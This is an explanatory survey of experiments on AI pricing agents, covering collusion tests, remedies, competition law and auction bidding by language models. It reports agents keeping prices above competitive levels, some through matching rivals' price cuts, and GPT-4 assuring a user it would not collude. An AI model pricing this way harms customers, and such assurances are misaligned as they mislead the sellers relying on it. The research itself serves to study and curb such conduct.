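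GPT-5.2 matched a 10% price cut in full, with a response of 1.01, compared with 0.45 for its placebo. Its plans included rules for matching cuts, and one included the aim of preserving a "stable $1.81 focal equilibrium". Tran and Yu rebuilt that session with the same history and notes, but told the agents to consider only the current period. The response fell to 0.40, about what ordinary competition would produce, although the rule for matching cuts was still in the notes.

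However, GPT-5.2's ability to punish did not reliably lead to a profitable cartel. Prices settled at a cartel-like level in only two of eight sessions. In another, both firms charged far more than a monopolist would and earned 61% of the Nash profit. Average profit was 1.14 times the Nash level, which is close enough to Nash to be due to chance. Tran and Yu ran 100 periods per session, against 300 for Fish and colleagues, and prices in two sessions were still falling at the end. With so few sessions, their results don't contradict the higher average profit that Fish and colleagues found for the same model.

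Written threats did not reliably predict behaviour. Qwen3-8B, when allowed to reason, mentioned price wars or retaliation in about 15% of its responses but did not retaliate. GPT-5.2 mentioned them in 46% of its responses and did match price cuts.

### Equal profits, different responses

Tran and Yu also trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small LLM, by reinforcement learning against different rivals. Before training, the model charged far more than a monopolist would and ignored its rival. After training, they paired each agent with a copy of itself and forced one of the two to cut its price by 10%. The table shows the results for one training run of each type.

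| Rival during training | Price between copies | Profit relative to Nash | Response to the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 1.50 | about 1.05 | 0.00 |
| One that copies the agent's last price | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.00 |
| One that often undercuts | 2.00 | 1.49 | 1.00 |

The agents in the last two rows charge the same price and earn almost the same profit. The agent whose rival copied its last price learned to keep its price high because undercutting was unprofitable. But this rival never cut its price first, so the agent never learned how to respond to a cut. When the agent plays against a copy of itself, neither punishes a price cut. A firm that cuts from 2.00 to 1.80 earns about 42 instead of 33 in that period, and the copy continues to charge 2.00.

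The agent trained against a frequent undercutter learned to match its price cuts because doing so raised the agent's profit in the next period. As a side effect, the agent can enforce a high price against a copy of itself. A price war would have stopped the undercutter for ten periods and earned more than matching, but the agent rarely tried one and never learned to. When Tran and Yu forced some price wars during training, the agent learned to wage them, though mostly in situations like the forced ones.

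The matching agents enforced the high price in only four of nine training runs, two of them narrowly. Because 2.00 is above the monopoly price, price cuts of up to 5% were profitable even when the rival matched them, while cuts of 20% lost money. These are tiny models, and larger ones or longer training might produce different strategies. Even so, the experiment shows that profits and prices alone are not enough to distinguish an enforced cartel from an unenforced one.

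### From high prices to collusion

The case for saying that a pair of AI agents colludes needs five premises, and the studies support them unevenly.

1. *The price is above the one-shot Nash price.* Calvano and colleagues showed this for Q-learning algorithms, and Fish and colleagues for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. It isn't true of LLMs in general, since Tran and Yu found that the gpt-oss models priced close to Nash even with the prompts of Fish and colleagues.

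2. *The price isn't just a mistake or a fixed habit.* The Q-learning algorithms were close to a best response, so they were not missing an easy profit. GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all three currency units when it was the only seller, which suggests at least basic competence. Most of the open-weight models that Tran and Yu tested fail here, because their prices changed with the currency.

3. *A rival would respond to a price cut more strongly than ordinary competition requires.* This is well supported for Q-learning algorithms, and also for GPT-5.2, where the forced cuts met a full match. For GPT-4, the regression can't establish it, and Tran and Yu did not test that model.

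4. *The response makes the cut unprofitable.* It clearly did so for Q-learning algorithms. In the two cartel-like sessions of GPT-5.2, cheating cost the firm 0.28 and 0.41 of one period's Nash profit. That looks like a penalty, but cuts against the placebo version lost about as much, partly because the cheat's own later prices changed. Tran and Yu therefore rely on the size of the response rather than the loss.

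5. *The agents keep prices high because of this threat.* Q-learning algorithms priced competitively when they had no memory or little patience. For GPT-4, the implanted plans provide some support, since warnings about price wars raised its prices. GPT-5.2 charged almost exactly the Nash price when told to ignore future profits, which fits an explanation based on threats, though the instruction may have changed its behaviour in other ways too.

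The case for collusion is strong for Q-learning algorithms in this market. For GPT-5.2 it is plausible in a minority of sessions, and for GPT-4 it has a gap at the third and fourth premises. Fish and colleagues call their result "algorithmic collusion", but they explicitly use a broad definition, under which learning algorithms need only produce supracompetitive outcomes without human design. Their evidence meets that definition but doesn't establish collusion in the stricter sense, which requires a threat.

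### Why the cause matters if customers pay the same

If two firms charge 1.81 instead of 1.47, each buyer pays 34 cents more, whether or not either firm would have punished the other for cutting its price. That is a good reason to measure the harm from high prices without waiting for proof of collusion, but the cause still matters for deciding how to bring prices down.

For the two trained pairs that charge 2.00, the effect of a competitor with better software depends on how the agents respond to price cuts. If neither agent responds, the competitor can profit by undercutting them, and this alone may bring the price down. If the agents match cuts, the competitor may find that it earns more by leaving the price alone, so better software could entrench the high price.

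When high prices depend on retaliation, the remedy is rules that make price cuts harder to observe or to answer quickly. Those rules would do nothing about an agent's habit of charging double the cost. If the price depends on the currency unit, the remedy is a different model or prompt, or more training. Qwen3-32B's near-monopoly price fell when the currency changed, so someone who looked only at prices could easily choose the wrong remedy for it.

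Tran and Yu acknowledge that the distinction is less sharp for LLMs than for human cartels, because prompts affect threats as well as habits. A single instruction to ignore future profits stopped GPT-5.2 from matching price cuts in full. But the seller writes the prompt and has little reason to add an instruction that could lower its profits. A well-meaning seller may not know there is a problem. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 through ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered that it would not, and nothing in P1 would look suspicious to a merchant who wanted to maximise profit.

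## What sustains or breaks high prices in mixed markets, and the remedies

Most pricing experiments pair an agent with a copy of itself. Real competitors are likely to use different software, plan over different horizons and have different data. These differences matter because the threat of punishment deters a firm from cutting its price only if its rival can notice the cut and the firm cares about the consequences.

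### Patience and data

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) varied these conditions one at a time. The agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter open model derived from DeepSeek-R1 and competed in the simulated market described earlier, where the Nash price is 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.92. The prompt gave each agent a discount factor and up to 100 rounds of history, but not the demand formula. Each condition had ten runs, which ended once prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds. Two patient agents, with a discount factor of 0.95, charged 1.80 on average, 22% above the Nash price. Two short-sighted agents, with a discount factor of zero, charged the Nash price of 1.47.

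When a patient agent faced a short-sighted one, their prices averaged 1.62, or 10% above the Nash level. Threats alone should not keep prices that high, because they cannot deter a seller that ignores the future. But a patient seller can also gain from a high price without making threats. If its rival always picks the most profitable reply to the last price it saw, the patient seller does best to charge about 1.64. The rival then charges about 1.55, and the patient seller earns 23.7 instead of the Nash profit of 22.3. In the one run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient agent charged 1.65 and the short-sighted one 1.60. The remaining 10% may therefore have arisen without collusion.

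In another condition, both agents were patient but only one could see its rival's past prices. The average price was 1.58, 7% above Nash. Keppo and colleagues explain this with a model in which the rival detects a price cut with probability ρ. With the profits used earlier (10 from colluding, 18 from undercutting once and 4 from competing), collusion requires a discount factor of at least

8 / (8 + 6ρ)

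This is 0.57 if the rival always notices, 0.73 if it notices half the time, and 1 if it never does. The seller with more data has the incentive to undercut, because its rival is less likely to notice. In the detailed run, the agent with less data stayed at 1.60. The agent with more data tried 1.65, got no response, and settled at 1.55.

Keppo and colleagues repeated these tests with GPT-5-mini, with five runs per condition. Differences between the agents again lowered prices. Two patient agents charged 57% more than the Nash price, compared with 36% when one was short-sighted and 42% when one had less data. Even the lowest average price, 2.00, was above the monopoly price.

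### More sellers, and different software

Keppo and colleagues also increased the number of patient sellers. They compared every price with 1.47, the Nash price for two sellers, but with more sellers the Nash price falls and the monopoly price rises. The table shows both prices recalculated from the demand formula.

| Sellers | Average price | Above 1.47 | Nash price for this number | Above that price | Monopoly price | Rounds to settle |
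|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 22% | 1.92 | 195 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 46% | 2.00 | 208 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 23% | 2.05 | 542 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 15% | 2.10 | never |

Three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price. Five priced closer to the competitive level, but the 3% figure overstates how competitive they were, especially because 1.51 is the average lowest price in the final round.

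A likely reason five sellers did worse than three is that punishment is harder to target with more sellers. A seller that cuts its price to punish one rival also hurts the three that did nothing wrong, and they may mistake the cut for another attempt to undercut. Impatience can't explain the difference, because the agents had a discount factor of 0.95, and sustaining the monopoly price requires only about 0.4 with two sellers and about 0.6 with five.

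Pairing the 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter one hardly changed prices. The average was 1.78, 21% above Nash, although prices took 458 rounds to settle. Both agents were patient and could see each other's prices, so there was no theoretical reason to expect a large drop. The two models also come from the same family, so this tests the effect of size more than of design.

Pairing an LLM with a Q-learning algorithm had a much larger effect. Keppo and colleagues first trained the algorithm against a copy of itself. When it then faced the LLM, prices never settled. They ended about 2% above Nash if the algorithm had stopped learning and 8% above if it continued. Tran and Yu's forced price changes suggest a reason, since their Q-learning algorithms also cut prices when a rival raised its own. An LLM that tries to lead prices upwards would then cause the algorithm to cut its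 price.

Nobody forced a price cut in these experiments, so they leave open which of the high prices depended on threats.

### What the agent sees

Sellers also choose how their agent receives information and how often it sets a price. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tests how much these choices matter. In its main market, two sellers offer identical goods that cost them 0.10 each. Customers buy 1,000 units from the cheaper seller at any price up to 0.36, and split their purchases if the prices are equal. The sellers choose from 21 prices, and 0.126 is the highest that both can charge without either gaining by undercutting the other.

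In one setup, an agent running on Gemini 3 Flash set a price every period after reading the raw record of the last 100 periods, including its rival's prices. In the other, the agent acted only every 25 or 50 periods. It read a summary of how well each of its own prices had performed, without the rival's prices, and gave each possible price a probability. Software then used those probabilities to draw the actual prices at random. Customers kept 15% of the surplus when copies of the first agent competed, and 95% when copies of the second did.

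Bichler and colleagues then changed one feature at a time in the market with slightly different products. Asking the agents for probabilities instead of a single price left prices at about the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history each roughly halved the gap between the agents' price and the Nash price. With all the changes together, the agents' price was above the Nash price by only 13% of the gap between Nash and monopoly. With raw histories and visible rival prices, 96–99% of the agents' notes discussed the rival, compared with 3–6% when the agents had neither.

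These results fit the idea that an agent can't sustain a high price by reacting to a rival it can't see. But each variation had only five runs, and the results varied widely. Bichler and colleagues had picked the 25-period setup partly because it came close to Nash in earlier trials against copies of itself, so its competitive prices are less surprising. They picked the 50-period setup for its high prices and profits, after discarding the setups that learned worst, and it still ended near the competitive price.

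A seller might voluntarily choose the more competitive setup. Against four standard learning algorithms, the 25-period agent earned 71–72% of the industry's profit by undercutting rivals that were slow to adapt.

### One seller holds the price, another undercuts it

When Bichler and colleagues mixed agents with different setups, one agent often held a high price while the other sold just below it, a pattern they call "anchor-and-harvest". In one run, an agent with raw histories charged the maximum of 0.36 in each of the last 100 periods. Its rival, which worked from summaries but could see prices, matched that price two-thirds of the time and otherwise charged one step less, 0.347.

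When both sellers charge 0.36, each sells 500 units and earns 130. When the rival undercuts, it sells all 1,000 units and earns 247, and the first agent earns nothing. Over time, the rival averages about 169 per period and the first agent about 87. The first agent would earn only about 6.5 per period if both charged 0.113, one step above cost, so it can rationally tolerate some undercutting instead of starting a price war.

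In another run, the rival could not see the first agent's prices but could tell from its own sales that high prices were working. Both agents' prices rose and fell in cycles, and the average price fell to 0.26, still more than twice the competitive level. Three-agent markets that mixed the two setups ended near the competitive price, while four agents with raw histories kept the price at 0.36. These are all single runs, so the outcomes are possible but their frequency is unknown.

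*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) provides stronger evidence on mixtures, with 20 runs of each. Lee ran a market of four sellers with slightly different products for 200 periods, using cheap models from four companies with reasoning at its lowest setting. In markets that mixed two models, each model ran two sellers. The table shows what share of a monopoly's extra profit the sellers earned. The Nash price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

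| Models in the market | Share of extra monopoly profit | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% | 2.29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 1.91 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 24% | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 nano | −15% | 2.62 |
| Gemini and Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 |
| All four | 2% | 1.41 |

The GPT sellers earned less than the Nash profit because they charged too much, not because they competed. Overall, mixed markets were not significantly less profitable for sellers than single-model markets. Only the market with all four models was clearly more competitive than the single-model average, and half of its runs ended near the Nash price. The differences between the other mixtures are suggestive, but none is significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

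Lee attributes the pattern mainly to where prices start and when they stop moving. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50. Prices fell quickly for about 30 periods and then mostly stopped changing, so markets with Gemini settled at a higher level. After that, Gemini responded to a new undercut by cutting its own price only 22% of the time, and Claude only 18%. Many of these undercuts may have been just a cent or two, so the rates are weak evidence of how the models would respond to a large one. Still, they suggest that inertia kept these prices high more than any threat of retaliation did.

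As in Bichler's example, the seller that kept prices up earned less. In the market where Gemini competed with DeepSeek, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. That small difference cost each Gemini seller 28% of the gap between Nash and monopoly profit. A regulator looking for the firm that led prices up would therefore identify the one that gained less from the higher prices.

The same thing can happen when firms choose quantities and total output determines the price, which economists call Cournot competition. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) had five GPT-4 agents run firms with market shares of 35%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%. In three runs, prices averaged 12–32% above the Nash level. The four larger firms produced less than in the Nash equilibrium, while the smallest produced more and earned over twice its Nash profit.

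The difficulty of detecting extra output can also explain this. The agents saw total output but not who had produced it. If the smallest firm doubles its output, the total rises by only 5%, which is easy to miss and hardly worth punishing. Deshpande and Jacobson call the larger firms' restraint deliberate, partly because GPT-4 found the Nash quantities when its opponents always played them or always chose their best response. That is good evidence of competence, but they didn't test whether a large firm would punish another for producing more.

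### German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence is *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024) by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, which studied the spread of pricing software among German petrol stations. According to Lee's summary, margins in places with two competing firms rose after both adopted the software, but not when only one did. This is consistent with the software weakening competition. If it had only improved demand forecasts, a single adopter should have gained too.

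The researchers could not observe who used the software, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how a station set prices. Stations that adopted it may also differ from others in ways that affect margins, although the researchers tried to correct for this. Higher margins don't show whether the software punished rivals' price cuts or just stopped cutting its own prices.

The study provides even less evidence about LLMs, because the stations' software predates them. But it shows that automated pricing can raise prices in a real market, which no simulation can show. It also suggests that the effect depends on whether all competitors automate, but it doesn't show what happens when one station uses Gemini and the other uses Claude.

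### What might bring prices down

The simplest remedy is to tell agents not to collude, but the evidence on whether this works conflicts. When Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, the price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above cost. But in *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), a written ban on collusion brought no reliable improvement across 90 runs. Those agents chose quantities of several goods, and could collude by leaving each good to one firm. The models and prompts also differed, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results. When the instruction does work, sellers can lose most of their profit. At a price of 1.04, each of Keppo's sellers earns about a tenth of what it would earn in the Nash equilibrium.

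Limiting the data that sellers' agents have about rivals can lower prices by making price cuts harder to detect. It did so in Keppo's experiments and in most of Bichler's, but one of Bichler's agents reached a high price using only its own sales data. Shops also can't easily hide their prices from each other while showing them to customers. A platform could still give sellers' agents delayed or summarised data, as Bichler and colleagues suggest. Confidential data, such as what customers paid after discounts, are easier to restrict.

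Software diversity is an unreliable remedy. It worked when an LLM faced a Q-learning algorithm and when Lee combined four models, but markets with both Gemini and Claude were the most profitable for sellers in Lee's study. A regulator would need to know which combinations compete, and model updates could change which ones do within months. Forcing large firms to compete is more direct. When Deshpande and Jacobson replaced the agents of the two largest firms with programs that always chose the most profitable response to last period's output, prices came close to the Nash level. But those programs used the exact demand and cost formulas, which a regulator normally would not know.

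A platform can change sellers' incentives through its rankings, for example by showing only the cheapest seller. Suppose this raises the one-off profit from undercutting from 18 to 20, because the undercutter gets every customer, but also lowers the profit from competing from 4 to 2. With a collusive profit of 10, the discount factor needed for collusion is (20 − 10)/(20 − 2), or about 0.56. This is almost the same as before, because the worse price war offsets the larger gain from undercutting. If the platform also lets the seller that cut first keep its prominent place, so that it earns 6 during the price war, the required discount factor rises to 10/14, or about 0.71.

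*Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) examines platform rules that steer customers towards sellers that cut prices. In theory, these rules can help even when sellers collude. In simulations with Q-learning algorithms, the gains sometimes required rules that considered past behaviour and did not treat all sellers equally. The rules are untested on LLMs. Rewarding undercutting should help against agents that hold a high price out of habit, but only if at least one of them notices the reward.

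Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had much more success with penalties than with their written ban. They published a "governance graph", a fixed set of rules stating which conduct is allowed, what sanctions follow a violation, and how a firm can return to good standing. One program checked public market results for signs of collusion, and another applied the listed sanctions and logged them. Severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%. In the earlier example, an expected penalty of 3 per period for colluding would reduce the profit from 10 to 7 and raise the discount factor required for collusion from 0.57 to 0.79.

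This is promising, but the experiment used two-firm markets. Someone also has to run the system and decide what counts as evidence. The experiment measured success by market structure, and the sanctions also depend on market results, so agents may partly have learned to avoid suspicious patterns. In a real market, the system could also punish a firm for specialising in a product it is better at making.

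Audits can show which remedy a market needs, though they can't lower prices themselves. Bichler and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its memory, its data and how often it sets prices, against a range of opponents. They also want firms to log what the agent saw and when a person overrode it. Lee found that DeepSeek sellers were much more profitable alongside Gemini than alongside each other, so testing an agent only against copies of itself is not enough. An audit should also include forced price cuts like Tran and Yu's.

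### Competition law in late 2026

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Firms that charge high prices independently, even while watching each other, don't violate it. Prosecutors therefore have the strongest case when pricing software connects competitors.

That was the Justice Department's theory in *United States v. RealPage*. RealPage's software recommended rents to landlords using confidential data from competing landlords. The settlement the department proposed in November 2025 would bar the software from using competitors' confidential data to recommend rents. RealPage could train its models on such data only if the data were at least 12 months old. Keppo and colleagues see their result on unequal data as support for this approach, but the support is indirect because their agents lost access to a rival's posted prices, not to confidential data pooled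 by a supplier.

California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since 1 January 2026, restricts "common pricing algorithms", which it defines as any method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence a price. Using or distributing one is illegal as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or if someone coerces another person into adopting the price it recommends. The law also makes it easier to bring a case, because plaintiffs need not rule out in their complaint that the firms acted independently. If two shops separately use the same LLM and feed it each other's prices, the LLM might count as a common pricing algorithm, but the shops would not break this law without an agreement or coercion.

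Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements and "concerted practices", a looser form of coordination. Firms may still adapt independently to what their competitors do. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat a firm as responsible for its pricing algorithm much as it is for an employee. They allow firms to feed public data into such software, but warn that competitors who put sensitive data into a shared pricing tool may be colluding.

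The EU's Court of Justice applied similar reasoning to a shared platform in *Eturas* (2016). The operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system had sent travel agencies a message announcing a cap on discounts. The court held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice unless they distanced themselves from it. If only an AI agent reads such a message, it is less clear whether the firm knew of it.

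None of these rules clearly covers the agents in the pricing experiments. Those agents made no agreement, exchanged no messages and learned about their rivals only from market results. If two sellers used such agents and the agents charged real customers the monopoly price, the sellers probably would not have broken competition law in California or the EU.

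## Mechanisms that make honest reporting pay

Penalties and audits try to correct agents in markets whose rules reward bad behaviour. Mechanism design can also look for rules under which participants do best by reporting their private information honestly. Under such rules, an agent has no reason to guess what its rivals will do, and the reports show who should trade with whom.

### Two standards of honesty

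A mechanism is strategy-proof if reporting honestly is each participant's best choice whatever the others do. Bayesian incentive compatibility is a weaker standard, which requires only that honesty be best on average for a participant who knows the probabilities of the others' possible values and expects them to be honest too.

Suppose Ada and Ben each have an agent bidding for a bike in a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid. Each agent knows only that the other principal's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $20. In equilibrium, both agents bid half their principal's value. If the bike is worth $10 to Ada, a bid of b beats Ben's with probability b/10, so her average gain is (10 − b) × b/10. That is $2.50 at a bid of $5, but only $2.10 at $3 or $7.

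The auctioneer's software can do the halving instead. The agents report values, the higher report wins, and the winner pays half of what it reported. Ada's agent still wants to end up with a bid of $5, so it should report its true value of $10. This mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible. It isn't strategy-proof, because if Ada's agent found out that Ben's was going to report $7, it would do better to report $7.01 and pay about $3.50.

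The same construction works for any mechanism with an equilibrium. Software can replace the mechanism by collecting everyone's values and making the moves each participant would have made in equilibrium. If someone could gain by reporting a false value to the software, they could also have gained in the original mechanism by acting as if they had that value, so the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium. The revelation principle is the result that whatever a mechanism achieves in equilibrium, another mechanism can achieve with honest reports. Proving that no mechanism can produce some outcome therefore only requires ruling out those in which honest reporting is an equilibrium.

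*Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) traces the principle to work from the 1970s and notes that it holds only under certain conditions, including that the auctioneer will follow its own rules. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) treats limited commitment to the rules as a separate topic.

### The second-price auction

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the bike is worth $10 to Ada and $7 to Ben. If both agents bid honestly, Ada gets the bike for $7 and gains $3. The table shows her gain for other combinations of bids.

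| | Ben's agent bids $7 | Ben's agent bids $9 | Ben's agent bids $11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ada's agent bids $8** | $3 | $0 | $0 |
| **Ada's agent bids $10** | $3 | $1 | $0 |
| **Ada's agent bids $12** | $3 | $1 | −$1 |

Bidding $12 instead of $10 changes the result only if Ben's agent bids between those amounts, and then Ada pays more than the bike is worth to her. Bidding $8 changes the result only if Ben's agent bids between $8 and $10, and then she loses a bike she could have bought for less than it is worth to her. Ben's agent can't gain by lying either. It loses with an honest bid of $7. To win, it would have to bid more than $10, and Ben would then pay $10 for a bike he values at $7.

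The auction is strategy-proof because a bidder's own bid determines whether they win but not the price they pay. The same was true of the bike seller, who received the loser's ask.

### Paying for the loss to others

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism extends this idea to several goods. Participants report what each possible outcome is worth to them, and the mechanism selects the outcome with the highest total. Each participant then pays the loss it causes the others, which is

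(the others' best total without it) − (the others' total in the chosen outcome)

In the second-price auction, Ben would have had a bike worth $7 if Ada had stayed away, so Ada pays $7.

Suppose the seller also has a bike trailer. Ada wants only the bike, at $10, and Ben now wants only the trailer, at $7. Chloe wants both or nothing, at $12. Ada and Ben win because their combined $17 is more than Chloe's $12. Ada pays $12 − $7 = $5, which is the value Chloe would get if Ada were absent minus the value Ben gets now. By the same rule, Ben pays $12 − $10 = $2.

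Ada's gain is $10 − $5 = $5. This equals the total value of the chosen outcome, $17, minus the $12 that the others could have had without her. She can't affect the $12, so her agent does best when the total is as high as possible. An honest report makes the mechanism maximise the true total. If her agent reported $4 instead, Chloe would win with $12 against $11, and Ada would lose her $5 gain.

VCG has serious drawbacks. The seller receives only $7 here, although Chloe would have paid up to $12. A bidder can sometimes gain by using false names. With ten items, bidders may also have to value over a thousand combinations.

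When the participants own the goods themselves, VCG can also require outside money. Rowan valued Celine's folding bike at $100, and we assumed that Celine would accept as little as $40. If they trade, VCG charges Rowan the $40 in value that Celine gives up and pays Celine the $100 in value that Rowan gains. Someone else would have to supply the missing $60.

### Why some good deals must fail

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no other mechanism can solve this problem completely. Their theorem concerns one buyer, one seller and one item, and it makes these assumptions:

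- Each party knows its own reservation value but only the probabilities of the other's, and the two values are independent.
- The possible values cover two continuous ranges that overlap, so the parties can't be sure in advance whether a trade is worthwhile.
- Both parties care only about their average gain, and neither takes part if it expects to lose.
- Nobody outside the trade provides money.

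Under these assumptions, no mechanism has an equilibrium in which the parties trade whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost, and only then.

VCG helps to explain why. It produces every worthwhile trade, but each one needs a subsidy equal to its whole surplus. Any other mechanism that produces the same trades and makes honesty optimal must give each buyer and seller the same average gain as VCG, apart from a fixed fee. A fee would drive away the buyers with the lowest values and the sellers with the highest costs, who gain nothing from trading, so the subsidy is unavoidable.

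The standard example has value and cost each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The best feasible mechanism then trades only when value exceeds cost by at least 1/4. Small gaps between value and cost are more likely than large ones, with a gap of d having probability density 1 − d. If every worthwhile trade took place, the average surplus would be

∫₀¹ d(1 − d) dd = 1/6

Starting the integral at 1/4 gives 9/64, which is 27/32 of 1/6, or about 84%. The mechanism misses almost 44% of worthwhile trades, but these are the trades with the smallest gains.

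A simple procedure can achieve this. Suppose Rowan's value and Celine's cost can each be anywhere from $0 to $100. Their agents submit sealed prices and trade at the midpoint if Rowan's offer is at least as high as Celine's ask. In one equilibrium, Rowan's agent offers two-thirds of his value plus $8.33, and Celine's asks two-thirds of her cost plus $25. If the bike is worth $60 to him and $40 to her, the offer is $48.33 and the ask is $51.67, so they don't trade and a surplus of $20 is lost.

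Better negotiators can't remove every such failure. By the revelation principle, the limit also applies to agents that haggle in free text for as long as they like, provided they play an equilibrium and the other assumptions hold. Agents that always told each other the truth could do better, but each principal would then have a reason to tell its own agent to misreport. The LLMs in Liang and Xu's experiment almost always reached agreement, but both sides knew that a deal was worthwhile, so the theorem did not apply.

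### Making honesty obvious

Participants in a strategy-proof mechanism may still report dishonestly if they don't realise that honesty is best. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) defines a stricter condition. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if, at any point where a participant could first depart from its honest strategy, the best result it could get by departing is no better than the worst it could get by staying honest.

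The second-price auction fails this test because you have to consider each possible rival bid separately to see that bidding above your value doesn't help. If an item is worth $10 to you, a bid of $11 might win it for $5, while an honest bid of $10 might lose. Comparing those two outcomes is misleading, because a rival who bids $5 would lose to either bid.

An ascending clock auction has the same result but passes the test. The price rises step by step, bidders drop out, and the last one left pays the price at which the runner-up quit. Suppose the item is worth $10 to you and the price is $6. Quitting gets you nothing, while staying until $10 gets you nothing at worst. Above $10, staying can't earn you anything, so quitting is the best choice. You can work this out without thinking about your rivals.

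In Li's laboratory experiment, people played the best strategy significantly more often in obviously strategy-proof mechanisms than in equivalent ones that were only strategy-proof. The difference persisted after five rounds with feedback. But some strategy-proof mechanisms have no obviously strategy-proof version, including a well-known method for exchanging houses among three or more owners.

### How LLMs bid

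In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested five LLMs in auctions where all three bidders ran on the same model. Each bidder was told its own value and instructed to maximise expected profit. In a second-price auction, the right bid is the full value. In a first-price auction, bidding the full value earns no profit, and the equilibrium bid with three bidders is two-thirds of the value.

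The table shows how far bids were from these benchmarks on average, as a percentage of the average benchmark bid. The figures for people are approximate because they were reconstructed from the summary statistics of older experiments.

| Bidders | First-price | Second-price |
|---|---|---|
| People | 25% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 28% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 3% |
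| Llama-3-8B | 38% | 55% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1% | 0.2% |

GPT-5-mini, a small reasoning model from August 2025, bid almost perfectly in both first-price and second-price auctions. The three larger but older models did better in second-price auctions, as people do. But GPT-4o and Gemini mostly bid too little in those auctions, whereas people mostly bid too much.

Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, found a likely reason in the short plans that models wrote before bidding. The most common plan in second-price auctions was to bid just below the item's value to keep a profit margin. That makes sense in a first-price auction, but in a second-price auction it can only make the bidder miss worthwhile purchases. GPT-4o planned to do this about equally often under both rules. As a result, it bid too much in first-price auctions (82% of its value) and too little in second-price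 ones (88%).

### Whether the format or an explanation helps

The ascending clock largely corrected these mistakes. Zhu and colleagues compared it with sealed second-price bidding for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the open-weight Gemma 3 27B, with values from $0 to $49. Sealed bids were $2.67 too low on average, while bidders in the clock auction dropped out about $0.50 too early. Gemma's shortfall fell the most, from $5.30 to $0.30. Shah and colleagues also found smaller errors with a clock for every model that produced enough data. GPT-5-mini produced no data because it stated the right strategy immediately and never completed the step-by-step procedure.

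Some explanations also helped with sealed bids. The average size of the error fell from $3.20 to $1.95 when the prompt explained that a bid determines whether you win, not what you pay. It fell to $1.29 when the prompt also set out what happens if you win and if you lose. These results are less certain than the benefit of the clock, since they narrowly miss statistical significance after correcting for all 20 prompts tested.

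Advice to think harder was less useful. Asking models what the other bidders would do increased their average error from $3.16 to $3.93. Asking them to consider the worst case for each bid made them write about worst cases much more often but hardly changed their bids. The most direct explanation improved the bids, yet none of the 600 plans written after it repeated its main point. Someone who checked only the models' stated reasoning would have misjudged both the worst-case prompt and the explanation.

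Zhu and colleagues deliberately chose older models that still made mistakes. They also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but these models' sealed bids were off by only $0.03 on average under the ordinary description, so a better format or explanation could hardly improve them.

But one change of wording misled Claude Sonnet 5. In the new description, the highest bid by anyone else sets a "price to win", which the winner pays. This is the same rule, but Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70. In 145 plans, mostly with this wording, it derived the correct bid for a first-price auction instead. That bid is two-thirds of the bidder's value, which is about $8 too low when values average $24.50, so the model must have made this mistake almost every time. Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rose to about $2.20, while the two GPT-5 models were unaffected. One phrase in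 the prompt also changed GPT-4's bids in the first-price auctions of Fish and colleagues, so a designer should test a description on the models that will read it.

### Q-learning algorithms that bid low

The auction format can affect Q-learning algorithms even though they learn only from their payoffs and so can't misread a description. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) had two of these algorithms compete in a million auctions for an item worth 1 to each. The algorithms could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and kept one value estimate for each bid, with no record of past auctions. Both bidding 0.95 is an equilibrium in a single first-price or second-price auction. Over 1,000 runs, the seller's average revenue was 0.95 in second-price auctions and 0.24 in first-price ones.

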